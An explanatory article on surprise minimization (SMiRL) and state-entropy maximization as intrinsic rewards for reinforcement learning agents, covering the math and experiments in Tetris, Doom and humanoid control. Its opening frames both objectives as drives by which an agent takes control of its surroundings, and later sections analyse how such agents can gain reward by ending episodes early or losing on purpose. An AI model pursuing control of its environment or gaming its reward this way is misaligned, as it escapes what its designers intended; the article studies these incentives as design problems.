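# Surprise minimization and state-entropy maximization as drives toward control

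## What do state entropy and surprise measure?

State-entropy maximization and surprise minimization are two ways to train a reinforcement learning agent that has no task. Such an agent is a program that improves its behaviour by trial and error. A state-entropy maximizer learns to spread its time over as many different situations as it can reach, while a surprise minimizer learns to keep its experience close to what it has experienced before. Both objectives are based on the entropy of a probability distribution, with opposite signs. Either one can lead an agent to take control of its surroundings. A state-entropy maximizer can gain access to more situations this way, for example by opening a locked door, and a surprise minimizer can stop a changeable environment from producing more surprises.

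### Agents and their rewards

An agent acts in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which is a full description of it at that moment. The agent receives an observation from its sensors, which may show only part of the state, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. For a robot in a house, the state includes the position of every object in every room, while an observation might be a single camera image. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has seen, and may involve chance, such as "turn left with probability 0.7". In the simplest mathematical setting, the Markov decision process, the agent observes the state itself, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

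Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent a numerical reward after each step and adjusts the policy to raise the expected total. Usually a designer writes the reward to express a task, such as scoring points in a game. An intrinsic reward replaces or supplements it with a number computed from the agent's own experience. The name comes from psychology, where it refers to the tendency of intelligent creatures to act without goals set from outside, as Kiefer (2025) recounts in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, formally define an extrinsic reward as a fixed function of state and action, and an intrinsic reward as one that depends on the agent's policy or on the environment's transition probabilities, and so can change as the agent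 learns. For example, a point for reaching the exit is extrinsic, while a bonus for entering a room that the agent rarely enters is intrinsic because it shrinks as the agent visits the room more often.

### From surprise to entropy

Suppose a model assigns probability p(s) to a state s, and the agent then encounters s. The surprise of that encounter is

−log p(s).

An event that is certain to happen has zero surprise, an event of probability one half has 1 bit, and an event of probability one quarter has 2 bits. Because surprise is the negative logarithm of probability, the surprise of several independent events occurring together is the sum of their individual surprises. Base 2 gives surprise in bits and the natural logarithm gives it in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. "Surprise" here is a technical term and doesn't imply any feeling.

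Entropy is expected surprise when the probabilities are the true ones. For a distribution d it is

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s).

State entropy and surprise here depend on the state visitation distribution, the share of time a policy spends in each state. Suppose a world has four rooms, and the state is the room the agent is in. An agent that divides its time equally is in each room with probability 1/4. Every visit carries 2 bits of surprise, so the entropy is 2 bits. Another agent spends 90% of its time in one room and splits the rest evenly over the other three. Its usual room carries 0.15 bits of surprise and each of the others 4.9 bits. The large surprises are rare, so the entropy, which is the average surprise, is only about 0.63 bits.

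These figures depend on what counts as a state. If the state also recorded which corner of the room the agent stood in, both agents could have higher entropy without changing their behaviour. For continuous quantities, such as the angle of a robot's knee, p is a probability density, which can exceed 1. Surprise and entropy can then be negative, and their values are informative mainly when compared on a common scale.

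### Spreading visits out

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, asked what an agent could usefully learn in an environment without any reward signal. One natural answer, they proposed, is a policy whose visits are as close to uniform as possible:

maximize H(d_π) over policies π.

Here d_π is the visitation distribution of policy π. They weight it by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a visit at step t counts in proportion to γ^t. Later work uses other weightings. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) averages over the steps of one episode, a run of limited length. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, drop the discount and use the long-run share of time spent in each state, arguing that discounting limits the agent to a horizon of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps and so neglects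 distant states.

Spread-out visits suggest reach partly because an entropy of H bits requires at least 2^H distinct states. An agent that never enters the fourth room cannot exceed log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, however evenly it divides its visits among the other three. To come near the maximum, a policy has to visit even the hard-to-reach states often.

Such a policy is hard to find because entropy is not a concave function of the policy, so simple hill-climbing is not guaranteed to reach the maximum. Entropy is concave in the visitation distribution, however, and the method of Hazan and colleagues uses this. It repeatedly estimates how often the current policy visits each state, sets a temporary reward that is higher for rarer states, finds a policy that does well on that reward, and adds that policy to a mixture. If the estimation and policy-finding steps are accurate enough, the mixture provably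 comes within any chosen margin of the maximum.

The experiments tested the method on a simulated car in a valley, a pendulum and a four-legged robot called Ant, using a close relative of entropy as the training objective. In all three cases, the agent learned within a few rounds to get to the reachable states, and its entropy rose. As more policies joined the mixture, Ant reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time. The experimenters compressed Ant's 29-dimensional state to seven dimensions and sorted it into bins before counting visits, so they measured the entropy of a fairly coarse description of the state.

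An agent can still spread its visits evenly across states without discovering much. Suppose an agent rolls a four-sided die at the start of each run, goes straight to the room with that number and stays there. Over many runs it divides its time almost equally among the rooms, so the entropy of its visits is close to 2 bits, but in any single run it sees little beyond one room. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a three-state environment in which one of the possible first actions would reveal an unknown fact about how the environment works. Every policy that maximizes visitation entropy in this environment picks an uninformative state at random and stays in it. *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (2023) instead measures the entropy of visits within a single finite trajectory.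 The die-rolling agent scores close to zero on this measure, and the highest-scoring agent visits all the states about equally often.

State entropy also depends on how time is treated. In *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) add up the entropies of the agent's location at each step, whereas Hazan and colleagues average the distribution of locations over time and then take its entropy. The entropy of the average is never smaller than the average of the per-step entropies, and it can be much larger. For example, if an agent always starts in room one and patrols the four rooms in a fixed order, its location at any given step is certain, so the entropy at each step is zero. But it spends a quarter of its time in each room, so the entropy of the time-averaged distribution is 2 bits.

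### Drawing visits in

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, aim to minimize state entropy, which they describe as the opposite of Hazan's aim. Their agent fits a model p to the states it has met and receives the reward log p(s), which is high for familiar states. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, give both rewards, log p(s) for minimizing state entropy and −log p(s) for maximizing it.

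Neither agent knows its true visitation distribution d. It has only the learned model p, and the average surprise it experiences under that model is

−Σ d(s) log p(s) = H(d) + KL(d‖p).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ d(s) log (d(s)/p(s)), the extra surprise from using the wrong model. It cannot be negative. In nats, log x never exceeds x − 1, so Σ d(s) log (p(s)/d(s)) is at most Σ p(s) − Σ d(s), which is at most zero, and the divergence is the negative of the first sum. Average surprise is therefore an upper bound on entropy, and the two are equal exactly when the model matches the true distribution.

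The agent that spends 90% of its time in one room has a state entropy of 0.63 bits, but its average surprise is 2 bits if its model rates all four rooms equally likely. As the model learns the agent's habits, average surprise falls towards 0.63 bits without any change in behaviour, but it can fall further only if the agent changes what it does.

Average surprise is never lower than entropy, so an agent that gets its average surprise down to 0.7 bits has an entropy of at most 0.7 bits, however poor its model. Maximizing surprise doesn't guarantee high entropy, because model error also raises surprise. If an agent visits the four rooms equally often while its model predicts the 90% pattern, its average surprise is 3.7 bits, although the entropy of four rooms cannot exceed 2 bits. The other 1.7 bits are model error. Tiapkin and colleagues remove this error by treating exploration as a game between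 two players. A forecaster predicts the visits from past counts, and a sampler receives a reward of −log of the forecast probability for each state it visits. Because the forecaster keeps correcting its errors, the sampler can get a high reward in the long run only by spreading out its visits, and the value of the game is exactly the maximum entropy.

Surprise minimization and state-entropy maximization are exact opposites only when they refer to the same distribution. Berseth and colleagues point out that novelty-seeking methods measure surprise against all prior experience, while SMiRL measures it within each episode. After the die-roller has spent a few steps in its room, a model fitted to that episode assigns the room high probability, and surprise falls towards zero. The die-roller's behaviour is therefore close to ideal both for a surprise minimizer judged on each run and for an entropy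 maximizer judged over many runs.

An entirely predictable sequence can still score badly under the minimizer's reward, because "surprise" here means that a state is unfamiliar. The patrolling agent's route is perfectly regular, so its surprise would be zero under a model that predicted each room from the one before. But the basic SMiRL model is a single distribution over states and ignores their order. It converges to a probability of one quarter for each room, which gives the patroller 2 bits of surprise at every step.

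### Three entropies that are easy to confuse

Papers on reinforcement learning also use "entropy" for quantities that have little to do with how widely an agent travels. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write two of them out. The entropy of actions in a state, H(A|s), measures how randomly the policy chooses. The entropy of the next state given the action, H(S′|s,a), measures how random the environment's response is once the agent has chosen. Neither is the entropy of visited states, and the three can vary almost independently, as some agents in the four rooms show (all figures in bits):

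| Behaviour | Actions | Visited states | Next state, given the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols the rooms in a fixed order | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Stays in one room and presses one of four dead buttons at random | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always presses the same button, which sends it to one of the four rooms at random | 0 | 2 | 2 |

State entropy causes the most confusion, because a popular family of algorithms, often called "maximum entropy" reinforcement learning, rewards random actions and does not directly concern which states the agent visits. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) use a small example to show that action entropy and state entropy are not interchangeable. Two of three available actions lead to the same state, and the third leads to a different one. Choosing uniformly maximizes action entropy but sends the agent to the shared state two-thirds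 of the time, which gives a next-state entropy of 0.92 bits. Choosing the third action half the time raises next-state entropy to 1 bit but makes the actions less random.

The gap between random actions and varied states can widen over longer stretches. Tiapkin and colleagues study the entropy of whole trajectories, which splits into action entropies and next-state entropies. In a deterministic environment, choosing actions uniformly at random maximizes it. But a walker who flips a coin at each step of a long corridor mostly stays near the start, and a policy that maximizes trajectory entropy generally spreads its visits less than one trained to maximize visitation entropy. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) therefore limits its claims to the randomness of actions and measures visited states separately, pooling 50,500 observations per training run. On that measure,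 its method showed no consistent improvement over Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that rewards random actions.

An agent can raise the entropy of the next state given the action only by going where outcomes are random. Visitation entropy does not separate this variety from the variety an agent produces by its own choices, so the patroller and the agent at the random button both score 2 bits. Baram and colleagues separate the two, one step at a time, by splitting the entropy of the next state under a policy into the environment's own randomness and a remainder that depends on which action the agent takes. They set the first part aside as undesirable for control and train on the second. Empowerment measures an agent's influence over its future by how large that second part could be made.

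## How does SMiRL train an agent to avoid surprise?

SMiRL (Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning) computes its reward, log p(s), from the states the agent has visited in the current episode. After each step, SMiRL adds the new state to this history, so the agent's actions also affect which states will count as familiar later.

### One episode, step by step

Let p_θ be the model, where θ stands for its adjustable numbers, or parameters. Training repeats the following loop:

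1. At the start of an episode, the program erases the history and resets θ. The policy keeps everything it has learned from earlier episodes.
2. The policy takes in the state s_t, the parameters θ_t and the step count t, and chooses an action.
3. The environment moves to a new state s_{t+1}, and the agent receives the reward log p_{θ_t}(s_{t+1}).
4. The program adds s_{t+1} to the history and refits the model, which gives θ_{t+1}.
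5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode ends. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses the recorded experience to improve the policy.

The model and the policy therefore learn on very different timescales. When Hugessen and colleagues reimplemented the method, they trained each agent for 10 million steps with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each available action. Their Tetris games lasted at most 200 steps, so the model restarted at least 50,000 times while the same policy kept learning.

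Suppose the state is a single grid cell that was on in 9 of the past 10 steps, so the model gives "on" a probability of 0.9. If the cell is on at the next step, the agent receives a reward of ln 0.9, or −0.105 nats, and if it is off, ln 0.1, or −2.30 nats. After an "off", the model has seen 2 offs in 11 steps, so the reward for another off would be −1.70 nats. Step 3 comes before step 4 because if the program refitted the model before scoring the new state, the reward for even the first off would be −1.70 nats, since the model would already have counted it.

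In *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, a plain-language account of the method, Berseth (2020) writes the reward as the probability itself rather than its logarithm. Both versions rank single states in the same order, but the total reward equals the negative of the total surprise only with the logarithm. The logarithm also gives more manageable numbers. If each of 200 independent cells takes a value that had probability 0.9, the probability of the whole grid is about 7 in 10 billion, while its logarithm is about −21.

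### What the model can recognise

For games on a grid, the model sets each cell's probability of being on to the fraction of past steps when it was on. These probabilities define independent Bernoulli distributions, so the surprise of the grid is the sum of the surprises of its cells. Hugessen and colleagues use a separate layer of cells for each type of object, so a 10-by-10 map with three types of object would need 300 probabilities.

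If a cell has never been on, its estimated probability of being on would be zero, and the first time it turned on would bring an infinite penalty. A working program therefore has to keep every probability slightly above 0 and slightly below 1. With a minimum of 0.001, the penalty for the first appearance is 6.9 nats. The designer chooses this minimum, which sets how large the penalty for a complete novelty can be.

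Treating the cells as independent also means that the model can't represent correlations between them. If two lamps are always either both on or both off, each half the time, the model learns a probability of one half for each lamp. It then assigns 1.39 nats of surprise to every combination, including a single lit lamp, which has never occurred.

For continuous quantities, SMiRL can use a Gaussian, the bell curve, with a mean μ and standard deviation σ taken from the history. The surprise of a value s, in nats, is then

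ln σ + (s − μ)²/(2σ²) + 0.92.

The agent lowers this by staying near the mean, which also shrinks σ and so lowers the first term. But a Gaussian has only one peak. If an agent has spent half its time at −1 and half at +1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the reward is highest at 0, where the agent has never been.

Hugessen and colleagues fit a Gaussian to each pixel when the agent plays an Atari game from images. Pixels are a crude basis for judging familiarity, because a slight camera movement can change most of them. Berseth and colleagues therefore also fit a Gaussian to the latent code of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from it. Two images with similar contents can then count as similar even if their pixels differ.

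### Why the policy needs to see the model

For example, an agent in a doorway between two rooms will get more reward by returning to the room where it has spent the episode. The doorway looks the same whichever room that is, so a policy given only the current state could not distinguish the two cases, and the reward for going left would appear to change for no reason.

Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, analyse this problem for rewards that encourage exploration. In their example, the reward differs between odd and even steps. The best policy switches its behaviour at every step, but an agent that cannot tell odd steps from even ones cannot follow it. This makes the environment effectively partially observable, because something that determines the reward is hidden from the agent. To fix this, they add the hidden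 quantities to the agent's input. SMiRL also does this. Its policy acts on the augmented state (s_t, θ_t, t), and the reward is a fixed function of this and the next state.

The step count matters because θ alone does not determine how the model will change. If a cell was on in a fraction p of n past states, the next refit gives

p′ = (n·p + x)/(n + 1),

where x is 1 if the cell is now on and 0 if it is off. When p is 0.9 and n is 10, a single off lowers p to 0.82. When n is 1,000, it lowers p only to 0.899. An agent late in a long episode has to behave differently for much longer to change what is familiar. In an episode of fixed length, the step count also shows how much time is left for any change to pay off.

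For grid games, θ has the same shape as the grid. Hugessen and colleagues pass the state through one network and θ through a second, then combine the two outputs to estimate the value of each action.

These extra inputs give the agent many more distinct situations to learn about. Creus Castanyer and colleagues expected neural networks to handle that better than a shifting reward. In their experiments, the extra inputs improved several kinds of exploration, including one that rewards −log p(s) under a Gaussian model. That reward is SMiRL's with the sign reversed, so the result is good but indirect evidence for SMiRL's design. Adding such inputs is harder when the reward depends on an autoencoder that is still learning. Each update to the autoencoder's weights changes the code for a given image, which changes the reward, and there are usually far too many weights to give the policy as inputs.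 Creus Castanyer and colleagues trace the shifting rewards of several novelty-seeking methods to the same cause.

### Accepting surprise now for less later

The algorithm trains the policy to maximize total future reward, so the least surprising next step is not always the best one. Suppose an agent outdoors experiences 2 nats of surprise at every step because of the weather, or 200 nats over 100 steps. If it instead builds a shelter, the first ten steps bring 4 nats each because the work puts the agent in unfamiliar situations. The remaining ninety steps, spent indoors, bring 0.2 nats each. The total is 40 + 18 = 58 nats, less than a third of the total for staying outside.

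Whether the agent should build the shelter depends on how many steps remain and how heavily it discounts future surprise. Building adds 20 nats of surprise compared with ten ordinary steps outdoors, and each step indoors is 1.8 nats less surprising than one outdoors, so building reduces total surprise only if at least 22 steps remain when the agent starts work. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Hugessen and colleagues use, total discounted surprise is 49 nats if the agent builds and 127 if it stays in the rain. With a factor of 0.9, staying in the rain is better, at 20 nats against 27.

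These figures hold only if life indoors is unsurprising. At first it would be surprising, because the agent's history consists of life outdoors. Berseth describes two ways for the agent to raise its reward. It can visit states that are already familiar, or visit states that change the model so that later states become more familiar. The shelter raises reward in the second way, because time spent indoors makes later indoor states more familiar.

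For example, a model might have two cells. One is on when there is open sky above the agent, and it was on in 9 of the past 10 steps. The other is on when rain is falling on the agent, and it has been on half the time, at random. If the agent now takes cover, both cells go off and stay off.

| | Outdoors | Under cover |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at the next step | 0.80 nats | 3.00 nats |
| Surprise at the 90th step | about 0.70 nats | 0.15 nats |
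| Total over 90 steps | about 65 nats | 41 nats |

Taking cover is the more surprising choice for about the first fourteen steps. After that, the model has been updated on enough covered states to make cover the less surprising choice. If the program froze the model after the first ten steps, each step under cover would continue to add 3 nats of surprise, for a total of 270 nats over 90 steps, compared with 72 outdoors. The agent would then have no reason to take cover.

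Similarly, Berseth reports that in Tetris, the model comes to assign high probability to boards with blocks only in the bottom row as an episode goes on. This gives the agent a reason to clear rows before the board fills up.

### Familiar today, different tomorrow

SMiRL's history resets each episode, so the agent need not behave the same way from one episode to the next. A household robot could keep a cup on the table throughout one episode and on the shelf throughout the next, and experience little surprise in either. The die-roller from the four-room example is an extreme case, since it picks a room at random each episode and stays there.

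The entropy of visits pooled over many episodes splits into two parts:

entropy of pooled visits = average entropy within an episode + I(episode; state).

The last term is the mutual information between the episode and the state, which measures how much knowing the episode helps predict the agent's state. SMiRL's reward affects the first term on the right but puts little constraint on the mutual information. For the die-roller, the first term is about zero and the mutual information is about 2 bits.

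This complicates the usual derivation of the reward. Hugessen and colleagues, following Berseth and colleagues, start from the inequality that the sum of the state entropies at each step is at most the total expected surprise. This holds for a model fixed in advance, but it can fail for SMiRL's model, which learns from the same episode it scores. At step 50, the die-roller is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms, so its location has an entropy of 2 bits, yet its expected surprise is close to zero. Expected surprise cannot fall below the entropy of the new state given the history so far, which is zero for the die-roller once it has reached its room. Summed over an episode, these conditional entropies give the entropy of the whole sequence of states after the first.

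A lifelong history would train the agent on both terms, but it would also preserve the agent's early mistakes. An untrained Tetris player loses game after game, so tall, untidy stacks would dominate the history and count as familiar for a long time. Resetting the history each episode lets a trained policy build it from its own competent play.

### What happens when the agent dies?

With discrete states, no probability exceeds 1, so the log-probability reward is never above zero. An agent can therefore increase its total reward by ending the episode sooner. Suppose it can either survive for 200 steps with 1 nat of surprise per step or lose the game after 20 steps with 3 nats per step. Its total reward is −200 if it survives and −60 if it loses, so losing scores higher despite the greater surprise per step.

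The simplest safeguard is to make every episode the same length, as Hugessen and colleagues do in two games of their own. Episodes last 100 steps on the small map and 250 on the large one in a maze game, and 100 and 500 in a butterfly-catching game. Their Tetris environment, taken directly from the code of Berseth and colleagues, sets only a maximum of 200 steps. A losing move carries a 100-point penalty, but this is part of the task reward, which a pure surprise minimizer never receives.

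Another detail of Hugessen and colleagues' training procedure reduces the incentive to lose. Before fitting the value network, they subtract the rolling mean from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. In the example above, an agent that usually survives has a mean reward near −1. Subtracting this mean changes the totals to 0 for survival and −40 for losing early. For an agent that usually loses, the mean is near −3, and the totals become +400 for survival and 0 for losing. Dividing by the standard deviation does not change which total is higher. Whenever the mean lies between the two average rewards per step, the life with less surprise per step has the higher total, however long each life lasts. The agent would still have an incentive to die early if the shorter life also had less surprise per step.

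Gaussian models have a different problem because densities can exceed 1, so rewards can be positive. If a robot's position varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the reward at the mean is +1.38 nats, and a longer episode raises the total. If position is measured in centimetres, the reward is −3.22 nats, and a longer episode lowers the total. The change of units lowers every reward by 4.61 nats. This does not affect comparisons between episodes of equal length, but it can determine whether an agent gains by ending an episode early.

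Fixing the episode length also leaves open what should happen after the agent dies. If the game restarts within the same episode and the agent's history carries over, dying lowers its reward only to the extent that the restart is unfamiliar. In Tetris, a restart empties the board, which may resemble the early part of the history more closely than a tall stack does, so the agent could clear the board without penalty by losing. If a frozen "game over" screen fills the remaining steps, the agent meets some surprise at first and then almost none, much as it does in the shelter. A large enough penalty for dying would discourage it in both cases, but the agent would then be working partly for a task reward.

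## What do surprise-minimizing agents learn to do?

To deal with early death in their experiments, Berseth and colleagues switched on "god mode" in the shooting game Doom, so that the player takes hits but cannot die. In Tetris they used soft resets, so that a lost game restarted instead of ending the episode. They trained SMiRL agents on Tetris, two Doom scenarios, a maze with pursuers and a simulated humanoid robot under constant disturbance. They chose these settings because unexpected events happen there even if the agent does nothing, whereas in most standard benchmarks little happens until the agent acts. The agents never received the game score or a reward for staying upright, which the experimenters used only to judge the results.

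The experiments compared SMiRL with two novelty-seeking methods. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) rewards an agent for reaching outcomes that its model of the environment fails to predict. Random Network Distillation (RND) rewards an agent for observations on which a trained network fails to match the output of a fixed random network, which tends to happen when the observation is new. The experiments also included an "oracle" agent, trained directly on the task reward, as a standard for good play.

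### Tetris and Doom

The Tetris board was four cells wide and ten high, and each piece covered three cells. At every step the agent chose a column and a rotation, and it lost if a piece touched the top row. Berseth and colleagues ran the experiment six times, each with a different random seed. Berseth reports that SMiRL played almost perfectly after 2,000 epochs of training. It matched the oracle and had stopped losing games.

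The cell-by-cell model explains much of this. Suppose a piece comes to rest in three cells that have been empty all episode. With a minimum probability of 0.001 per cell, those cells alone add about 21 nats of surprise, and they stay fairly surprising until the agent clears them or the model adapts. Losing would also empty the board, because of the soft reset, but the agent would first have to stack pieces through many rows of unfamiliar cells. Clearing rows near the bottom empties the board with less surprise.

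ICM did the opposite. According to Berseth, the agent made more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and its game scores got worse over time. Blocks in Tetris can pile up in a great many untidy ways, so an agent that seeks novelty has little reason to clear them.

In the two Doom scenarios, TakeCover and DefendTheLine, enemies throw fireballs at the agent. The agent could not die, so Berseth and colleagues measured how much damage it took, again over six seeds. The SMiRL agent learned to dodge the fireballs, even though its reward had no term for health or damage. A fireball exploding at close range changes much of the screen, and the resulting image is unlike most of what the agent has seen in the episode.

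### A humanoid under attack

The humanoid experiments used twelve seeds and measured the share of episodes in which the robot did not fall. In Cliff, the robot starts out sliding towards an edge. In Treadmill, it stands on a small platform that moves backwards at one metre per second. In Pedestal, random forces push the robot while objects fly at it.

On Cliff, SMiRL learned to brace the robot against the ground, which greatly reduced its chance of going over the edge. On Treadmill, it learned to jump forward, which kept the robot on the platform longer. The ICM agents jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the treadmill, which, in Berseth's words, maximized "the variety (and quantity) of falls".

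However, the surprise reward does not specifically favour standing. A robot lying still on solid ground is at least as predictable as one that balances. Falling lowers the reward because it takes the robot through many unfamiliar poses, and going over a cliff also leaves it somewhere new. Bracing at the edge is closer to lying still than to balancing. The robot learned a more athletic behaviour on the treadmill because the belt carries a motionless robot away. The same reward therefore produced more or less elaborate behaviour depending on what the robot had to do to keep its situation steady.

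### The haunted house and the cartoon shelter

In Tetris, good moves usually lower surprise soon afterward. HauntedHouse tests whether an agent will accept more surprise now in return for less later. Enemies pursue the agent from the left side of a map. They cannot enter a safe room on the right, but to reach it the agent has to go down hallways and through doors whose positions change between episodes, so the journey is at first more surprising than staying put. The SMiRL agent still learned to make the journey, and its surprise fell once it reached the safe room.

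This is the closest the experiments come to the shelter example. Berseth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a robot that builds a house against the weather, but they call this a cartoon, and they trained no agent to build one. In HauntedHouse the safe room already exists, and the agent only has to find it. The Tetris agent does change its surroundings, but the game deletes full rows automatically. Building a shelter would take a long series of actions, most of which would not reduce surprise until the structure was nearly complete. The experiments give good evidence that agents learn to dodge, brace, tidy and take refuge, but no evidence that they learn to build anything on that scale.

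### Which environments are unstable enough?

Berseth and colleagues picked environments to suit their method, so its success in them doesn't show how often it would work elsewhere. They therefore proposed a way to test an environment for instability. They train one agent to minimize the entropy of the states it visits and another to maximize it, then see where the entropy of a third agent, which acts at random, falls between the two.

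Suppose the minimizer reaches an entropy of 20 nats, the random agent 50 and the maximizer 55. Random actions produce almost as much entropy as the maximizer does, so skill is needed mainly to reduce it. If the random agent had reached only 25 nats, the environment would already be close to its calmest state, and skill would be needed mainly to increase entropy. The relative entropy gap expresses this comparison as one number. The gap is negative when the random agent is nearer the maximizer, which indicates an unstable environment, and positive when the random agent is nearer the minimizer.

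| Environment | Relative entropy gap | Suited to surprise minimization? |
|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (Doom) | −43.4 | Yes |
| Tetris | −10.4 | Yes |
| Gravitar (Atari) | +4.3 | Probably not |
| Berzerk (Atari) | +14.3 | No |

In Berzerk, robots hunt the player through a series of mazes and shoot, but danger alone evidently does not make an environment unstable in this sense. One likely reason is that a random player soon dies near the start, while a skilled one can reach new mazes and see far more. Minimizing surprise there would discourage the progress that the game rewards.

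The figures come from three seeds. Their signs are more informative than their sizes, because a Doom screen has far more parts than a 40-cell Tetris board. The test also depends on how well the two trained agents learned. If the minimizer missed an available way to keep surprise low, the environment would look more stable than it is. Running the test requires training a surprise minimizer, so it saves little effort compared with trying the method.

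Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, accept this restriction and describe surprise minimization as limited by design to unstable environments. Novelty seeking remains the more common choice for agents without a task. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared 24 intrinsic objectives by whether the agent's experience produced a world model that was useful for later tasks. The objectives they group under "entropy" reward visits to rarely sampled regions. Objectives based on curiosity, such as prediction error, did best overall. SMiRL's experiments tested instead whether the behaviour itself was useful in the environment where the agent learned it. An agent that keeps to a small set of familiar states might do well on that test and still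 gather experience that is of little use for learning other tasks.

### Adding surprise minimization to a task

Where there is a task, a designer can use surprise minimization as a supplement:

r = r_task + α·log p(s).

The weight α sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid a nat of surprise. Berseth and colleagues found that adding the surprise term sped up learning from task rewards. They used it in games and to make a humanoid steadier as it learned to walk. The surprise term gives feedback at every step, while a task may reward the agent only occasionally. But the two terms can conflict, because a walking robot has to leave places that have become familiar.

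*Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization* (Chen, 2020) tested whether adding a surprise-minimizing reward to the task reward helps agents cope with unfamiliar game levels. In CoinRun, the player crosses platforms and avoids monsters to reach a coin. In BossFight, the player dodges lasers and destroys an enemy ship. A program generates the levels of both games, so agents can be tested on new ones. The baseline agent used PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with the task reward alone. The other agents also received a surprise reward, based either on a Gaussian for each pixel or on the code from a variational autoencoder (VAE).

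| Game and model | α | Result compared with plain PPO |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, pixel Gaussians | 10⁻⁴ | Lower training scores, similar test scores |
| BossFight, pixel Gaussians | 10⁻⁶ | Higher test scores throughout |
| CoinRun, VAE | 10⁻³ | Much faster progress in training, no gain on test levels |
| BossFight, VAE | 10⁻⁵ | Slow start on test levels, later level with the Gaussian version |

The weights look tiny because the model sums surprise over all 4,096 pixels of a greyscale image. A change of one nat per pixel comes to 4,096 nats. Multiplied by the weight α, that is about 0.4 points in CoinRun, where task scores run up to 10, and 0.004 points in BossFight, where they run up to 12. Agents performed poorly when the surprise term dominated.

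Surprise minimization succeeds most clearly in BossFight, where it also best matches the task. The background hardly moves, so the ship, the player and the lasers account for much of the change on screen, and part of the player's aim is to survive. In CoinRun, the view follows the player, so every step towards the coin changes the picture. Chen suggests that the VAE agent did worse on new levels because its richer model overfitted the training levels.

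The results are rather weak evidence about generalization, which usually means that performance holds up on new levels. Late in the runs, even plain PPO scored higher on CoinRun's test levels (9.37) than on its training levels (7.78). Chen plots test scores by policy update, which suggests that the agents kept learning during the test. The method also differs from SMiRL by keeping a history across several episodes instead of restarting it in each one, so what counts as familiar depends on recent training as a whole.

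*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applies surprise minimization to energy pricing, where an agent influences electricity demand through prices. It adds SMiRL's reward to one for energy use, and a weight of about 0.12 worked best. In simulation, users' energy use was more consistent than with PPO alone at every stage of training, and the final policy produced a more stable environment.

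### Choosing what counts as familiar

SMiRL normally starts each episode with no history. Berseth and colleagues found that filling the history in advance could make the agent imitate the states in it. They gave the Tetris agent a history of desired board states, such as a box or a checkerboard pattern, and it placed pieces to approach the pattern. This required no demonstration of which moves to make and no other change to the algorithm.

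Suppose the seeded history gives each of the board's 40 cells a probability of 0.99 of matching the target. A perfect match carries only 0.4 nats of surprise, and each wrong cell adds 4.6. If the history is seeded with 100 copies of the target, ten steps of the agent's own experience make up only 9% of it. If it is seeded with only five, those ten steps make up two thirds, and the agent's early errors start to look normal.

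The method works best for a single arrangement that can stay in place. If the designer seeds the history with equal numbers of two different patterns, the independent-cell model assigns any mixture of them the same probability as either original, like the single lit lamp in the two-lamp example. The method also shows that a surprise minimizer has no inherent preference for calm or tidy states. Its preferences come from its history, so a designer who writes that history can choose them.

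### Adding curiosity

An agent may fail to find behavior that leads to less surprising states because it never tries the necessary actions. Berseth reports that combining SMiRL with ICM gave better results on the treadmill than SMiRL alone. The two rewards don't simply cancel out, because they measure surprise against different models. ICM rewards the agent when it predicts the result of an action poorly, while SMiRL rewards it for reaching familiar states.

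The agent's first jump forward on the treadmill may earn a low reward from SMiRL because the pose is new, and a high one from ICM because the landing is hard to predict. As the agent practises, the landing becomes predictable and ICM's bonus shrinks, but SMiRL still rewards the agent for staying on the platform. Curiosity can therefore help the agent discover a behaviour that surprise minimization then maintains. This works only if the agent can learn to predict the outcome. If part of the environment stays random no matter how often the agent observes it, prediction errors persist there, and the agent may keep returning for the bonus.

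### Teams and real robots

*Energy-based Surprise Minimization for Multi-Agent Value Factorization* (2020) applies surprise minimization to agents that learn to cooperate. It cites SMiRL but treats surprise as a sudden, anomalous change between consecutive states. A steady but unfamiliar situation would count as surprising under SMiRL's measure but not under this one.

*The Predicting Swarm* applies a related idea to groups of robots, using artificial evolution to select controllers that make few errors when predicting their robot's own sensor readings. Each robot senses the others, so a group can become more predictable by coordinating. The method produced collective construction and decision-making in simulation, and basic swarm behaviours and object manipulation on physical Thymio II robots, which are small wheeled machines. The experimenters could also steer evolution towards a desired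 behaviour by altering the predictors' outputs, much as seeding the history steers SMiRL. But minimizing prediction error is different from minimizing unfamiliarity, so the patroller from the four-room example would do well here and badly under basic SMiRL.

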